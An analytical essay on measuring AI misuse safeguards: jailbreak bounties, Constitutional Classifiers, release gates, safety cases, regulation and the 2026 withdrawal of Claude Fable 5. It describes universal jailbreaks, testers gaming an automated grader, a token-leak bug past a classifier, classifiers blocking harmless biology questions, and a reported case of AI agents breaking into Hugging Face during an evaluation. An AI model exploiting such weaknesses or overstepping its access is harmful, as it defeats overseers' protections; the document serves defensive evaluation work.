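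Protection also varied by type of request within a single model. Experts needed about five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological requests but only 10 minutes for another type. The time to first success is therefore meaningful only when reported with the type of harm. The institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, so its results differ only in how long the jailbreaks took to find.

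An attack is more dangerous if it works on many questions, because someone who wants to build a weapon needs many answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got answers to all ten test questions, but only $10,000 to a team that needed several prompts. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) raised the top prize to $50,000 and made the programme permanent. It is open only to accepted applicants, who sign a confidentiality agreement. An unclaimed prize is weak evidence of security unless the company also reports how many people tried and for how long.

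### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed results of this kind for its Constitutional Classifiers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start with a constitution, a set of written rules describing harmful and harmless content. The rules for chemical weapons, for example, list purifying restricted chemicals as harmful and explaining high-school chemistry as harmless.

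A model without safety training writes requests in every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. The researchers filter out accidental refusals, then use language models to translate the examples, paraphrase them and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. Another program generates new attacks from descriptions of old ones. The researchers add ordinary harmless queries to limit false alarms, then train an input classifier and an output classifier. The output classifier scores the answer after every token, so it can stop a harmful answer partway through. If a new threat appears, the researchers can change the rules and generate new training data.

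The researchers tested two versions, and people often quote the results as if they described the same system.

| | Prototype | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Test | Two months of human red-teaming | 5,681 held-out jailbreak prompts |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | Attack success fell from 86% to under 5% |
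| Refusals | About 44% of traffic on Claude.ai | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |
| Added computing cost | High | 23.7% |

A total of 183 active participants attacked the prototype. They could earn up to $15,000 for getting detailed answers to ten forbidden questions, and they submitted 113 reports. No report had answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers, though nine had answers to more than six. The headline figure of "over 3,000 hours" is the low end of an estimate from usage logs, which ranges from 3,242 to 7,417 hours with a mean of 4,720.

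This is a good result, but a system that refuses 44% of normal traffic isn't usable. A universal jailbreak may also exist even though none was found. If such jailbreaks turned up at random at a constant rate, finding none in 4,720 hours would be compatible with a rate of about one every 1,600 hours.

The improved version was usable, but the paper's evidence for its robustness comes from automated tests. These were fairly demanding, because the held-out prompts used attack techniques missing from the training data and the researchers had removed prompts that failed to get harmful answers from an unguarded model. However, they chose the classifiers' thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible in their jailbreak dataset, within limits on false alarms, which may have made the result look slightly better.

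The human testers also found problems that a dataset of prompts would probably have missed. One apparent universal jailbreak resulted from a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged the answer. In other cases, testers exploited the automated grader by rewording questions to be nearly harmless or by getting very long answers that collected points through volume. Some of the apparent successes may therefore have contained little dangerous information.

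### The public challenge

For a week in February 2025, Anthropic invited anyone to try to get a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two days, and one of them had a universal jailbreak. A second method was a borderline case of a universal jailbreak because it required feeding the model parts of an answer.

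The company counts 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours, but these figures include only people who passed at least one question. Altogether, 13,960 people tried the demo and spent more than 10,000 hours on it. Counting everyone's hours makes the system look nearly three times as hard to break, because the total includes many visitors who had no real chance of breaking it.

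An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, an advantage most criminals would lack. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could investigate accounts that kept triggering them and fix weaknesses. But a serious attacker could work for much longer than a week.

The challenge paid $55,000 in prizes, or about $15 for each of the 3,700 hours of testing, compared with about $20 an hour for the prototype. Human testing is cheap by this measure because only people who succeed win prizes, but the company must also pay staff to run the programme and check the reports.

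### The 2026 successor

Cunningham and colleagues compared four later systems, starting with a new version of the original design. They counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever an attack got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

| System | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 queries | Production traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
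| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system with a linear probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The reduction in compute is clear, but the evidence for greater robustness is weaker than it appears in the table. At the first system's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but one or none about 12% of the time. The final system may well be harder to break, but a single campaign with one success can't establish by how much.

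The campaigns also differed. For the last two systems, the team replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with marking schemes, and raised the top prize to $35,000. These changes probably helped the attackers and may therefore hide some of the improvement. For the denominator, the team counted only queries from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, because people using the free access for ordinary work would otherwise have made the system look safer.

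Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. They found none for the two-stage system either, but experts working outside the bounty did, with considerable effort and automated tools. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an automated method for finding universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems. A bounty measures what its participants can do, and better-equipped attackers may do much more.

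The final system's 0.05% refusal rate is about a third lower than the 0.073% rate of the newer version of the old design in production. Anthropic describes it as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. That comparison is too generous because the 0.38% was an increase of about 19 refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, which wasn't statistically significant.

### Do fixed tests overstate robustness?

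Many researchers think defences should be tested against attackers who adapt to them, because defences that did well against a fixed set of attacks have repeatedly failed once attackers knew which defence they faced. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) therefore reports results only from attackers who know the defence, and identifies the one defence for which this wasn't feasible. The paper doesn't treat the original evaluations as mistakes, since they used the attacks available at the time.

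In their survey of guardrails, Wang and colleagues tested fixed and adaptive attacks on Llama 3 8B. The table gives the share of attacks that got past the guardrail and also produced a harmful answer. The first column of results comes from 600 prepared conversations. In the other two, a program adjusted its attack to the system's responses, over several messages or in a single prompt.

| Guardrail | Fixed, several messages | Adaptive, several messages | Adaptive, single prompt |
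|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 91% | 49% |
| Llama Guard, checking output | 22% | 96% | 39% |
| WildGuard, checking input | 15% | 96% | 0% |
| GuardReasoner, checking input | 14% | 92% | 1% |
| GradientCuff | 12% | 64% | 36% |

WildGuard seems to prevent about a third of the successful attacks in the fixed conversations, but it prevents none by the adaptive program. Only GradientCuff, which uses the main model's gradients, makes a clear difference against that program, but it wrongly flagged 8.3% of one set of ordinary instructions.

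However, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adaptation, because the two columns come from different attack methods. With no guardrail, the adaptive attack succeeded 91% of the time and the prepared conversations 23%, so the adaptive attack was much stronger to begin with. Researchers could do so by recording the program's conversations with the unguarded model and replaying them against each guardrail. The last column also shows that an adaptive attack can fail completely. The program in that column modifies published jailbreak prompts, which WildGuard and GuardReasoner are probably good at recognising.

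Results on replayed attacks are especially hard to interpret after a classifier has changed. Sharma and colleagues ran a random 10% of the prompts from their red-teaming programme on several systems. The attacks succeeded 14% of the time against Claude's safety training alone, 2% with an input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. The improved classifiers did better still. But the red-teamers had written those prompts to beat the prototype, and the researchers acknowledge that people attacking the improved version directly might have succeeded more often. Even a model with no safety training gave harmful answers to only 16% of the prompts, because participants had often changed the question to get it past the classifiers.

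Testing with stronger attacks doesn't fix every error in an evaluation. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) describes a guardrail whose measured benefit was statistically significant in three of four comparisons or in none, depending on which text the guardrail was given during scoring. The attack, prompts and judge were the same each time. An adaptive attack wouldn't have revealed the problem, but a careful check of the evaluation software could have.

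### Why developers still need fixed sets

Human red-teaming is too slow to guide everyday development. Cunningham and colleagues tried different loss functions, numbers of layers and amounts of smoothing for their linear probe. Testing each design with a new bounty would have taken thousands of hours, and differences between the participants could have swamped the differences between the designs. Instead, they tested the designs on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier red-teaming, with every classifier set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. On these exchanges, the probe did almost as well as a classifier that needs much more compute.

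Fixed sets are also the best way to catch regressions, where an update breaks something that used to work. If a classifier caught a prompt last month and misses it today, the classifier or its software has changed. A bounty can't show this reliably, because this month's participants may be more skilled than last month's. Sangfor, the company behind *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, runs six public benchmarks after each update to check whether training on a new threat has hurt general performance.

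Fixed tests may still overstate security, as critics say, but these advantages mean that adaptive testing can't replace them. A developer can run the fixed set on every new version and reserve human attackers for the versions it might release. Drawing on experience, Cunningham and colleagues similarly recommend regular human red-teaming, because developers who rely only on synthetic tests can overfit to a limited set of cases.

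### Turning successful attacks into test items

Before a reported attack enters a dataset, a reviewer has to repeat it, confirm that the answer is harmful, and find out which part of the system failed. The 128-token error, for example, belongs in a test of the whole system. It should not be counted as a miss in the classifier's test set, because the classifier had flagged the answer.

A classifier trained on a single confirmed attack could learn to block its exact wording but miss similar attacks. *Rapid Response* (2024) addresses this by generating many similar jailbreaks from a few observed ones and fine-tuning the guardrail on them. In its benchmark, this substantially reduced the success of both observed and unfamiliar types of attack, with a modest increase in refusals of harmless queries. The training data should also include harmless prompts in the same style as the new attacks, as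 WildGuard's does.

Some examples should be held out of training for testing, and close copies shouldn't appear in both the training and test sets. *LiSA* (2026), which presents a guardrail that learns from reported mistakes, keeps all examples based on the same scenario on one side of the split. Cunningham and colleagues split their data by person, so none of the 7,000 test exchanges came from a red-teamer whose work they had used for training. Splitting by person is stricter, because people tend to reuse their own tricks. Sangfor sets aside at least 30 examples of each new threat to start training, then draws its test set from the remaining traffic.

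Successful attacks on a strong system are rare, so holding some back for testing leaves few for training. With 13 high-risk vulnerabilities, a developer might train on nine and keep four. Four are too few to give a useful miss rate, but each can serve as a pass-or-fail check on later versions. Variants generated from the four can show whether a fix works beyond the original wording, as long as the developer counts each attack and its variants as one attack.

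False alarms should go through the same process as misses. In *Teaching a Model to Read the Attacker's Goal*, a 2026 SecWest conference talk, Rajesh Khanna Bolloju describes AI agents that continually attack a live classifier. Confirmed misses and wrongly blocked prompts both go into retraining, and a new version ships only if recall holds up and false alarms stay within a set limit. The agents produce so many candidate failures that deciding which ones are real becomes a problem in itself, and errors at that stage end up in both the classifier and its test.

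## Using the results to decide on a release

Developers use test results to decide whether to replace a classifier with a new version and whether a classifier is good enough to protect a more capable main model. They can make the first decision mostly by comparing the two classifiers on the same tests. The second also depends on how much damage the main model could help someone do, which no classifier test measures.

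### A release gate for a new version of a classifier

A release gate is a set of results a new version must achieve before it goes into use. A workable gate has six steps.

1. Write down the pass marks before running any tests, along with the test sets, the size of each set and the name of the person who can grant an exception.
2. Set the new version's threshold to give the agreed false alarm rate on recent harmless traffic. Then measure its miss rate separately for each category of harm.
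3. Run it on attacks that got past earlier versions.
4. Run it once on a held-out set that nobody used during development.
5. Run it on live traffic without letting it block anything.
6. Release it to a small share of users, keep the old version ready, and watch the share of flagged traffic, user complaints and newly reported attacks.

A developer sets the pass marks before seeing the scores because anyone who has already seen them can usually find a reason why a failed category matters less. The marks also have to allow for chance. Suppose a developer wants to be 95% sure that the true miss rate for requests about biological weapons is below 2%. With 150 independent requests, the classifier would have to catch every one, and a classifier that really misses 1% would do so only 22% of the time. With 1,000 requests, a classifier could miss up to 12 and still meet the same standard, and one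 that really misses 1% would pass about 79% of the time.

A rule that no past failure may return works well for a short list of severe attacks. It is impractical for a list of thousands of minor ones, because almost any retrained classifier misses a few attacks that the old one caught, while catching more that the old one missed. A paired test, which compares the two classifiers on the same attacks, is better for the long list. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports "no material regressions" on old jailbreaks, which allows for some small ones.

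A developer can also replay a whole incident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI later tested the safeguards it had in production at the time and concluded in *Path to Astra* that they would have prevented the break-in. This test is useful as a permanent check on later versions, but it covers only one incident.

A failed version should be tested on new held-out items when it is resubmitted, because a classifier with a 5% chance of passing by luck has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts.

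In the live trial, the old version makes every decision and the software only records the new version's verdicts. Suppose that in 1,000,000 conversations the old version flags 5,000 and the new one flags 5,200, with 4,000 in common. Reviewers can sample the 1,200 conversations that only the new version flagged and the 1,000 that only the old one flagged to see which version was right. The trial measures false alarms well, but it is a poor measure of how often the new version misses harmful conversations, because they are rare. It also can't show how people will reword their requests once the new version starts blocking them.

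OpenAI does something similar for its main models, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). It took past conversations with GPT-5.5, replaced the last reply with one from GPT-5.6 Sol and had software label the results. It forecast that 8.6 in every 100,000 turns would break its harassment policy. To check the method, OpenAI also simulated GPT-5.5 and found that the simulated rates were typically off by a factor of 1.2 compared with that model's real traffic. Replaying old traffic through a classifier is simpler, since the classifier only has to judge existing conversations.

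### A better average with one severe failure

In this invented example, both versions have a false alarm rate of 0.5%, and each category has 1,000 independent unsafe requests.

| Category | Highest miss rate allowed | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 15% | 14% | 8% |
| Fraud | 12% | 11% | 6% |
| Self-harm | 6% | 5% | 4% |
| Biological weapons | 1.2% | 0.9% | 3.1% |
| Average | none set | 7.7% | 5.3% |

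The new version has a lower average miss rate and does better in three of the four categories, but it fails the gate because it misses 31 requests about biological weapons, compared with 9 for the old version. Chance is very unlikely to explain this increase. Even if the two versions missed entirely different requests, the least favourable case for finding a difference, McNemar's statistic would be 22² / 40 = 12.1, above the usual cut-off of 3.84.

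The developer could run the old version alongside the new one and block whatever either flags. That would restore the old catch rate for biological weapons, but the combined false alarm rate could reach 1%, so the developer would have to raise both thresholds and measure the misses again. If the classifier scores each category separately and false alarms stay within the limit, the developer could instead lower the threshold for biological weapons alone, which takes less compute than running both versions. If neither option works, the new version needs more training.

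Setting a separate limit for each category prevents an improvement on harassment from making up for a failure on biological weapons. A weighted average wouldn't prevent this. Even if biological weapons had ten times the weight of harassment, a big enough improvement on harassment would still offset the failure.

### From a miss rate to a risk argument

A classifier's miss rate can be acceptable with one main model and far too high with another. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes two kinds. An inability case rests on the model lacking the skills to cause the harm. Once a model has those skills, the developer needs a control case, which relies on refusals, classifiers and other protections, so a classifier's miss rate matters much more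 than in an inability case.

This example uses invented numbers to show how a classifier's miss rate combines with other safeguards. Suppose an attacker needs 50 useful answers to build a weapon. The classifier misses 5% of the attacker's disguised requests, the main model gives useful answers to 20% of the requests that get through, and the company bans an account after three flags. The average account would get 0.16 requests past the classifier before the ban and receive about 0.03 useful answers, so the attacker would need roughly 1,600 accounts.

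Now suppose the attacker finds a universal jailbreak that gets 90% of requests past the classifier and 90% of those past the main model. Each account then produces about 24 useful answers, so two or three accounts are enough. The classifier's miss rate on the test set is still 5%. The risk from a determined attacker depends mainly on how hard such a jailbreak is to find and how long it keeps working.

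The 20% also has to be measured on requests that the classifier missed. Measuring refusals on all harmful requests will give a lower figure if the main model and the classifier tend to fail on the same disguises. OpenAI trains the two separately to make their errors less alike. It reports that GPT-6 Astra, without classifiers, refused 97.3% of a set of high-risk biology jailbreaks, compared with 5.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The size of that gain is misleading because attack programs wrote the prompts to beat earlier models. But half of the prompts came from an attack program that OpenAI hadn't used to make training data, so the 97.3% is reasonable evidence that the training carried over to new attacks.

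*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could argue that its safeguards keep the risk of misuse acceptably low. Red-teamers estimate how much effort it takes to get around the safeguards. The developer uses that estimate to model how much the extra effort would discourage misuse, then compares the remaining risk with a threshold set in advance. Red-teaming continues after release, so the estimate changes as people find new attacks.

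The developer has to act before the risk crosses the threshold, so the argument depends on how long it takes to respond. The paper assumes one month, which it calls an "arbitrary stand-in" for however long a real developer would conservatively need. A developer that takes a month to retrain and deploy a classifier must therefore act on the risk it expects a month ahead. It can also withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 in 2026.

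The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* divides this work into five steps. A developer states what the safeguards must achieve, describes the safeguards, gathers evidence that they are sufficient, plans how to reassess them after release, and justifies its conclusion. Stating the requirement first serves the same purpose as setting pass marks before testing a classifier.

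### When part of the argument fails

OpenAI's cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 concentrate on universal jailbreaks, because a serious attack takes dozens or hundreds of turns and finding a new jailbreak for each turn would be slow and laborious. The AI Security Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours. Some worked on long tasks such as developing exploits, and the jailbreaks did not appear to reduce the model's abilities.

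The institute's testers had advantages that real attackers lack, including access to the exact policy wording and the reasoning of OpenAI's monitor. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix the jailbreaks the testers reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI therefore had to justify the release largely on other grounds. In its own tests, the models couldn't carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets without human help. The company also relied on account bans and rapid fixes, and argued that defenders would benefit from broad access.

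OpenAI's own automated search used more than 700,000 GPU-hours. With blocking turned off, the best universal jailbreak it found let the model solve 83.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a test of hacking skills, almost the same as the 83.6% it solved without the jailbreak. With the safeguards on, the model solved 10.0% of the tasks using the jailbreak, and after further fixes it solved 0%. This is good evidence that OpenAI blocked this attack, but the institute's results suggest that others remained.

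Four private red-teaming firms found no jailbreaks for GPT-6 Astra that met OpenAI's severity criteria, although OpenAI's internal searches found new ones that got the model to help with exploits. This was a stronger result than for GPT-5.6. OpenAI needed a stronger result because it classed Astra as its first model with "Critical" cyber capability, so it could no longer rely on the model being unable to attack well-defended targets.

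### What developers publish

Anthropic publishes both red-teaming results and refusal rates on real traffic for the classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues tested. OpenAI and xAI publish a different mix of results. The table combines figures from OpenAI's two system cards and xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026).

| System | Harmful requests caught or refused | Harmless requests refused | Test set |
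|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 monitor, biology | 94.8% | Not given | Real traffic, investigators' cases and synthetic examples |
| GPT-5.6 monitor, cyber | 80.6% | Not given | The same mix |
| GPT-6 Astra with safeguards, biology | 82.9% | 4.7% | BioTIER, from the nonprofit SecureBio |
| Grok 4.6, biology and chemistry | 100% | Not given | Autointent, xAI's internal sets of dangerous and benign queries |
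| Grok 4.6 with safeguards, cyber | 93.1% | 0.0% | HackerBench, an internal xAI set |

Readers can't use these figures to rank the systems, because the test sets follow different policies and OpenAI deliberately filled its monitor test with borderline and difficult cases. The descriptions also omit the number of test items, which matters most for the perfect scores. If xAI's 100% score came from 100 independent queries, the true miss rate could be as high as 3%.

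OpenAI reports recall separately for its checks on prompts and on the model's answers, along with an "overall" figure. For cyber, the prompt check caught 74.9% and the answer check 79.8%. If "overall" recall counts a conversation as caught when either check flags it, adding the prompt check cut the miss rate only from 20.2% to 19.4%. If the two checks' errors were independent, the miss rate would have fallen to about 5%. The checks seem to miss nearly the same cases, so using both adds much less protection than a reader would expect from the separate figures. On the same reading of "overall", the combined miss rate for biology was 5.2%, compared with 1.3% if the errors were independent.

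In SecureBio's test, Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused 4.7% of benign requests, compared with 1% for Sol. If the scores for harmful and benign requests follow bell-shaped distributions of equal width, the two systems separate them about equally well (by 2.7 standard deviations for Sol and 2.6 for Astra). A stricter threshold alone could therefore explain the whole change on this test.

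xAI used to publish results for its input filter separately. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) includes a miss rate for the filter, which was under 10% for restricted biology. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), the company describes the filter in words, as refusing "almost all direct requests" about restricted biology and chemistry. The Grok 4.6 figures don't separate the filters from the model's own refusals, and xAI uses the filters only on some of the products that run the model. A customer therefore can't tell how much protection would remain without them.

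Some of xAI's scores also got worse between versions. Grok 4.6 complied with 0.04% of attacks in xAI's standard jailbreak set, down from 0.73% for Grok 4.5, but its compliance on the public StrongREJECT set rose from 1.5% to 3.9%. A release rule that allowed no regression on any set would have delayed Grok 4.6 at least until someone explained the difference. xAI says it handles remaining failures by monitoring and patching.

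Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) focuses more on process. It identifies capability levels at which a model could pose severe risks without extra protections. According to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, an analysis by a service that tracks company policies, a safety case must then show that the risk is acceptably low, and a corporate governance body must approve it before general release. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro reached an early-warning threshold for cyber capability but not the critical level. Google could therefore still justify the release partly by the model's limited capabilities.

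Outsiders can test Meta's Llama Guard classifiers directly, as Harsh and colleagues did. These tests don't show how well Meta protects its own products, which may use other classifiers or thresholds.

Pass marks for safeguards are rare. OpenAI lists numerical thresholds for many of Astra's capability tests, such as 36.4% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, but gives none for its monitor's results. xAI is a partial exception, since its August 2025 Risk Management Framework allowed deployment only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. Outsiders could check a limit like that if they had the queries, but a system that refused everything would also meet it.

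### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. They commit to protections that withstand adversarial pressure, including jailbreaking. A developer that relies on a particular safeguard to justify accepting a risk must test whether the safeguard works as planned, whether people can get around it and whether it is likely to stay effective.

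The Code doesn't set a maximum miss rate. Developers set their own criteria for acceptable risk, justify them and report to the EU's AI Office. In July 2025, xAI said it would sign only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign at all. The Act's testing duty applies whether or not a developer signs the Code.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, apply protections, review before deployment whether those protections are adequate, and use outside assessors. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) quotes the Act's definition of catastrophic risk, which includes expert-level help with creating a chemical,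 biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect in January 2027.

California's law doesn't set a minimum standard for safeguards either, but it requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish. A company that wrote a maximum miss rate into its framework would be legally bound by it, while one that promised only "adequate" protection would have much more freedom. The law may therefore discourage the precise commitments that would be most useful to outsiders.

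### Fixed numbers or expert judgement

A release threshold chosen in advance is hard to reinterpret when a launch date is close. Outsiders can check whether a company met it, provided the company also publishes the test's size and false alarm rate. A fixed threshold is also practical because a developer may update a classifier every few weeks and can't assemble a panel of experts each time.

Critics of fixed thresholds point out that a score covers only what the test contains. OpenAI's monitor scores for GPT-5.6 did not show that expert testers could find universal jailbreaks within hours. Thresholds are also hard to justify. OpenAI says it had difficulty setting them for three of its new biology capability tests and relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. A threshold for safeguards would be at least as hard to set, because it depends on how many people would attempt an attack and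 how persistent they would be.

Strict rules can also block a release over a minor increase in risk. OpenAI's simulation predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% of replies with GPT-5.5 to 0.07% with GPT-5.6 Sol, an increase of about 40%. A rule against any significant increase would have stopped the release, but OpenAI judged that this one didn't materially change the risk. That judgment seems reasonable, since the rate was still low and OpenAI had compared several categories without adjusting for the number of comparisons.

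Expert judgement is much harder for outsiders to check. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group used an internal report to make its recommendation on Astra, and the public has only a summary. Some of the secrecy is justified, because details of the safeguards could help attackers. But without a stated standard, readers can't tell whether the evidence comfortably met OpenAI's requirements or the company lowered them to fit the evidence.

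A company should usually decide whether to release a classifier update by comparing its test results with fixed limits, because the classifier's job stays the same and test data is plentiful. For a more capable main model, the limits are better used to block a release than to approve one. A system that misses too many plainly worded weapons requests isn't ready, whatever experts think of the rest of the case for release. If the system passes, people still have to judge whether a skilled attacker could get around it and how quickly the company would notice. If the company makes an exception for a system that fails a limit, it should record the reason and the name of the person who approved it.

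## The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government restricted Anthropic's newest public model, Claude Fable 5, over a reported method of bypassing its classifiers. Anthropic withdrew the model from all customers three days after release and brought it back on 1 July with an additional classifier. The published evidence for each decision varied widely.

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Main published evidence |
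|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 | Red-teaming, plus tests on fixed tasks |
| 12 June | The government restricts Fable 5 and Anthropic withdraws it | A report of one bypass |
| 30 June | The government lifts the restrictions and Fable 5 returns the next day | A test of the new classifier on that bypass |
| 7 August | Anthropic narrows the biology classifier | Internal tests of how often it triggers |
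| 30 November | Anthropic announces that it has paused general releases of new frontier models | None |

### The launch

Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of organisations that defend important software. Fable 5, the public version, had extra classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to train a rival model on its answers. When these classifiers flagged a request in Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it, and the user saw a notice. In its launch post, Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

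According to the system card (Anthropic, 2026), the model without these classifiers wrote a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a security flaw) in 88.4% of attempts in a simplified test on the Firefox browser, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. The cyber classifiers have the same two-stage design as the later Constitutional Classifiers, a linear probe backed by a language model.

The clearest result on a fixed dataset comes from ExploitBench, in which a model tries to exploit 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. The classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts (99.3%), but these were repeated runs on the same 41 flaws, the tasks were undisguised, and the flag came after 27 turns on average. The result is good evidence that the classifiers eventually detect a long, undisguised hacking task, but weak evidence of how well they detect short or disguised requests.

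Anthropic relied on red-teaming to test disguised requests. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private firms spent thousands of hours red-teaming and found no universal jailbreak. The system card describes some of this work.

| Attacker | System attacked | Effort | Result |
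|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar classifiers | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for one task |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, then some steps of longer attacks |
| Trajectory Labs, a testing firm | Opus 4.8 with similar classifiers | Five days adapting an earlier attack | One Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks |
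| Anthropic's attack program | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per task | 5% of tasks completed |

The attack program completed 57% of the same tasks on Opus 4.8 with its normal safeguards, so the new classifiers were clearly harder to get past. The bounty is weaker evidence than the "over 1,000 hours" in the launch post suggests, because about 98% of the attempts targeted Opus 4.8. Participants also couldn't automate their attacks through Anthropic's API or rewind a conversation after a block. Even without these limits, finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours would be consistent with a true rate of about one every 330 hours.

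The AI Security Institute's results show why adaptive testing was necessary. Another outside tester had found that Fable 5 complied with no harmful single-message cyber requests, even with 30 published jailbreak techniques. The institute's red-teamers developed their own jailbreak and got answers to single-message cyber requests within a few hours. By the launch, they couldn't reliably complete long attacks, but they were still trying. Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand only "several days of continuous attack" by top experts, and planned to handle any successful attacks with monitoring and quick fixes.

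### Harmless questions blocked at launch

Anthropic blocked almost all biology requests at launch so that it could release Fable 5 sooner. An outside test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, gives an idea of how broad the block was. It put 120 multiple-choice exam questions to Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, and Opus 4.8 answered all of them.

| Subject | Questions blocked on Fable 5 |
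|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. Under Anthropic's policy at launch, most of the biology blocks were correct, and the four virology questions that got through were closer to being errors. The test's write-up treats the biology blocks as false alarms, which they are for anyone who wants help with homework. The classifier blocked school biology more often than virology, which the write-up emphasises, but with 15 questions in each subject, that difference could be due to chance.

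These results are compatible with Anthropic's figure of fewer than 5% of sessions, since most sessions have nothing to do with biology. The system card's refusal rate was even less likely to reveal the problem. Fable 5 refused 0.01% of harmless requests about sensitive subjects when tested without a system prompt, but the test presumably didn't count a refusal if the classifier flagged a question and Opus 4.8 answered it.

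The classifiers also interfered with independent benchmarks. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's accuracy on the science questions in GPQA Diamond fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. On agent tasks, the pass rate was 22.8% for those Fable 5 handled itself and 17.6% for those the safeguards sent to Opus 4.8. The combined pass rate was 22.0%, which implies that the safeguards diverted roughly 15% of the tasks.

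### The order of 12 June

On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic received a government order barring foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It said that the order gave no details of the security concern, but that it understood the concern to be a reported bypass of Fable 5's safeguards.

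The government's reasons are known mainly from press reports. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in the letter that military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). An administration official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the Commerce Department acted after another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, and that the administration had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release.

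Officials went further in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), saying that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave Fable 5 users the full cyber abilities of Mythos 5. They also said that Anthropic had dismissed the government's concerns. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything, and said that officials gave no details in their first call and asked it to take the model down within 90 minutes.

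### How serious was the bypass?

Anthropic argued that the reported bypass had exposed only a few minor software vulnerabilities that were already known, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. On 30 June, it reported that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model that Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same demonstration code.

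This is strong evidence that the answers in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new. It's weaker evidence about the bypass itself, because success on easy problems doesn't show whether the method works on harder ones. To find out, testers would need to try it on tasks that Mythos 5 can do and Opus 4.8 usually can't, such as the Firefox exploits. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its post doesn't describe such a test. The press accounts of the officials' stronger claim don't include technical evidence either.

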